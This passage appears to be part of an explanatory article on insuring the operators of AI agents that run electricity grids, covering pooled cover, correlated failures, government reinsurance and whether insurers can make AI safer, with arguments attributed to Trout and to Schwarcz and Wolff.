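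A pool like the nuclear one would also struggle to cover accidents that hit many operators at once. If 95 grid companies each promised up to $2 million after a serious blackout anywhere, they could raise $190 million, almost enough for one $200 million accident. But if a faulty update made 40 of their agents fail on the same day, the damage would be $8 billion, and many of the contributing companies would be facing claims of their own.

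Insurers can reduce the danger by limiting how many users of any one model they cover. They could also charge less to operators that can switch to manual control or that wait a week before installing an update. These measures would help more against a bad update than against a weakness that every copy of the model has had since training and that appears only in unusual weather.

The government could reinsure private insurers against losses too large for them to cover. The United States has shared the cost of large terrorist attacks with insurers since 2002. Tran warns that public support for AI companies could leave taxpayers covering the losses while the companies keep the profits. Charging operators in advance for the protection would reduce this problem, though the government would know as little as private insurers about how much to charge.

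### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Supporters of insurance expect insurers to pay victims, but also to inspect companies, reward those that take good precautions and refuse to cover reckless ones. Car insurers, for example, jointly fund crash tests. But insurance also reduces a company's reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect, and examines when they are likely to.

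Trout argues that insurers can do the most about rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Outsiders cannot punish a company by taking their business elsewhere, as customers might after buying a faulty product, and managers may be too optimistic about a disaster they have never seen. A blackout is similar in some ways, because many customers cannot change their electricity supplier and people hurt in the resulting traffic accidents may not be customers at all.

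The insurer must also be able to see what the company does, and must not attract customers by checking them less carefully. Trout therefore recommends that governments require cover only for AI catastrophes, preferably from one specialist insurer that the insured companies own together. A company could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, because that insurer would have little independence. A broad requirement with low limits would do less good, because it would mostly cover routine losses.

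This recommendation would create business for specialist AI insurers such as Trout's employer, although according to the article the company did not fund the research. The plan is meant for a handful of frontier developers, and many thousands of hospitals, utilities and banks could not easily share one insurer. But an industry might form its own. American nuclear utilities own one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants.

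Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more doubtful, based on the record of insurance against hacking, which they examine in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Insurers have sold this coverage for more than two decades but have struggled to learn which precautions work, partly because attackers keep changing their methods and useful data are scarce. Competition makes this harder because a customer can refuse a long inspection and buy from an insurer that sends a short questionnaire. AI insurers face similar problems, and AI models may change every few months.

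Insurance can help companies hide what went wrong. In an earlier study of how American companies investigate hacks, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that insurers often send in lawyers first, and that the lawyers may discourage investigators from writing a full report that victims could use in court. The insurer then loses information it needs to prevent the next attack. Trout argues that insurance works better with no-fault liability, because companies have fewer arguments against paying. But a company would still have a reason to hide its AI agent's role in an accident.

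Nuclear insurers have avoided some of these difficulties because they do not compete with one another for liability cover, their engineers inspect the plants, and reactors change slowly. A single insurer for grid companies could also avoid competition and carry out inspections, but the AI models would change faster than reactors do. It would have to judge each new version from tests and simulations, since large blackouts are too rare to reveal a company's risk.

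An insurer could therefore reward some precautions more easily than others. It can use reliable logs to confirm that the independent check ran before every large rerouting, and lower the premium if it did. It is much less likely to know how the underlying model will behave in an ice storm unlike any that engineers have simulated. For that kind of fault, compulsory insurance would still compensate victims and make the agent more expensive to use, but the operator would gain little from precautions that its insurer could not measure.
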